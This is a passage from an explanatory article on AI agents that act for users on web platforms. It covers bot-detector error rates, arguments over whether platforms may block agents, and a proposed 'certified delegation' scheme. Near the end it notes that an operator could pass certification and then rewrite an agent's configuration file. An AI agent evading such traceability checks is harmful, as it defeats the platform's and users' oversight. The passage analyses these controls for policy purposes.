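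Another of the five belonged to Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years. Hackers seized her accounts, and Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent in identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened. Proof of identity didn't help because Meta's complaint concerned what the account had posted. Her case involved ordinary hackers, but the owner of a hijacked agent would be in the same position if account holders had to answer for everything their accounts did.

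Even a very good detector will make some mistakes. Suppose a platform has a million accounts and 5% are fake, roughly the share Facebook estimates for itself. Its detector correctly judges 99% of fake accounts and 99% of genuine ones.

| | Flagged as fake | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | 49,500 | 500 | 50,000 |
| Genuine accounts | 9,500 | 940,500 | 950,000 |
| Total | 59,000 | 941,000 | 1,000,000 |

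About one in six of the flagged accounts belongs to a real person. On a platform with 2 billion accounts, the same detector would flag 19 million real people. That share rises as fake accounts become rarer. If only 0.5% of a million accounts were fake, the detector would flag 4,950 fake accounts and 9,950 real ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged accounts would be real.

A second check can remove most of these errors. If the platform retests the 59,000 flagged accounts with another method that is also 99% accurate, it will wrongly confirm only 95 of the genuine accounts as fake, but it will also release 495 fake ones. This works only if the two tests make mistakes for different reasons. A person flagged for typing too quickly will also fail a second test that measures typing speed. Automated appeals like Hanson's may have this weakness, whereas a human reviewer who asks for different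 evidence is more likely to notice the mistake.

Agents make the distinction between genuine users and bots less clear. A blind man who has an agent use a website for him is a genuine user, but his account behaves like a bot. A detector that is 99% accurate at spotting automation could correctly flag his account, but that would be a bad reason for the platform to close it.

### The argument for free delegation

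Pattison and colleagues would side with users like him. In their view, an agent merely exercises a right its user already has. They compare the agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient, where shutting out the relative also overrides the patient.

One objection is that platforms can forbid people to lend their accounts to friends, so they should be able to forbid agents too. Pattison and colleagues answer that a friend might otherwise have paid for access, while an AI agent would never have been a customer. They think an agent is more like a browser, which a platform shouldn't choose for its users.

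However, the agent's provider may profit. Alexandr Wang, who oversees Meta's AI models, told Axios that the company was exploring ways to earn money from commerce in Muse. That weakens the contrast with the friend, though most browsers also come from companies with commercial interests.

Many platforms refuse agents whatever their purpose. Pattison and colleagues cite X's head of product, who threatened to ban anyone experimenting with OpenClaw-style automation, and Amazon's and WhatsApp's terms restricting automated access. Amazon has also sued Perplexity, whose agent shops on users' behalf. In a preliminary ruling, the court leaned towards requiring permission from both the user and the platform. In March 2026, however, a court temporarily let the shopping agents continue.

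The platforms reply that they own the servers, and that American competition law generally doesn't oblige a company to help its rivals. Some told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one request can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. Agents also skip the adverts that pay for the site. And a platform that allows users' agents may also let in programs that copy text to train AI models. By one estimate, those programs produced up to 32 times as much traffic as users' agents in 2025.

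Pattison and colleagues would let platforms act on concrete risks, such as overload, fraud and threats to other people's privacy. They would also let platforms keep some places, such as support groups, for humans. They would not let a platform block agents merely to keep its customers from leaving, and they doubt that protecting advertising income is a good enough reason.

Platforms can object to spam on stronger grounds than property rights, because they let people comment on the assumption that they will post at a human pace. A user who could write 30 comments in an evening doesn't obviously have a right to post 10,000 through an agent. The principle that an agent may do whatever its user may do therefore needs a volume limit, which platforms could set as a proportionate restriction.

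In their economic model, Zhang and Xu compare three ways of settling the dispute. If the platform decides, it can wait until users and providers have put time and money into making an agent work on its site, then block the agent or demand a share of the benefit. Users and providers expect this, so they invest too little. If the user decides, that problem shrinks, but the provider has too little reason to prevent harm to outsiders because it doesn't bear the full cost of that harm.

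The third arrangement, certified delegation, requires an agent to have its user's explicit permission, which the user can withdraw. The agent must also keep auditable records, respect rate limits and collect no more data than it needs. The platform can't refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated, but it may block any uncertified one. Certified delegation does best in the simulations, which use illustrative values and don't estimate the effect on any real platform.

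The conditions are close to the measures that would help a target, so a platform could offer access on condition that the agent is traceable. This would suit Muse and Dots, whose providers control the software. It is much harder to apply to OpenClaw, because an operator could pass the check and then rewrite the agent's configuration file. The certificate would have to belong to the operator rather than the agent, and the platform would have to be able to suspend it.
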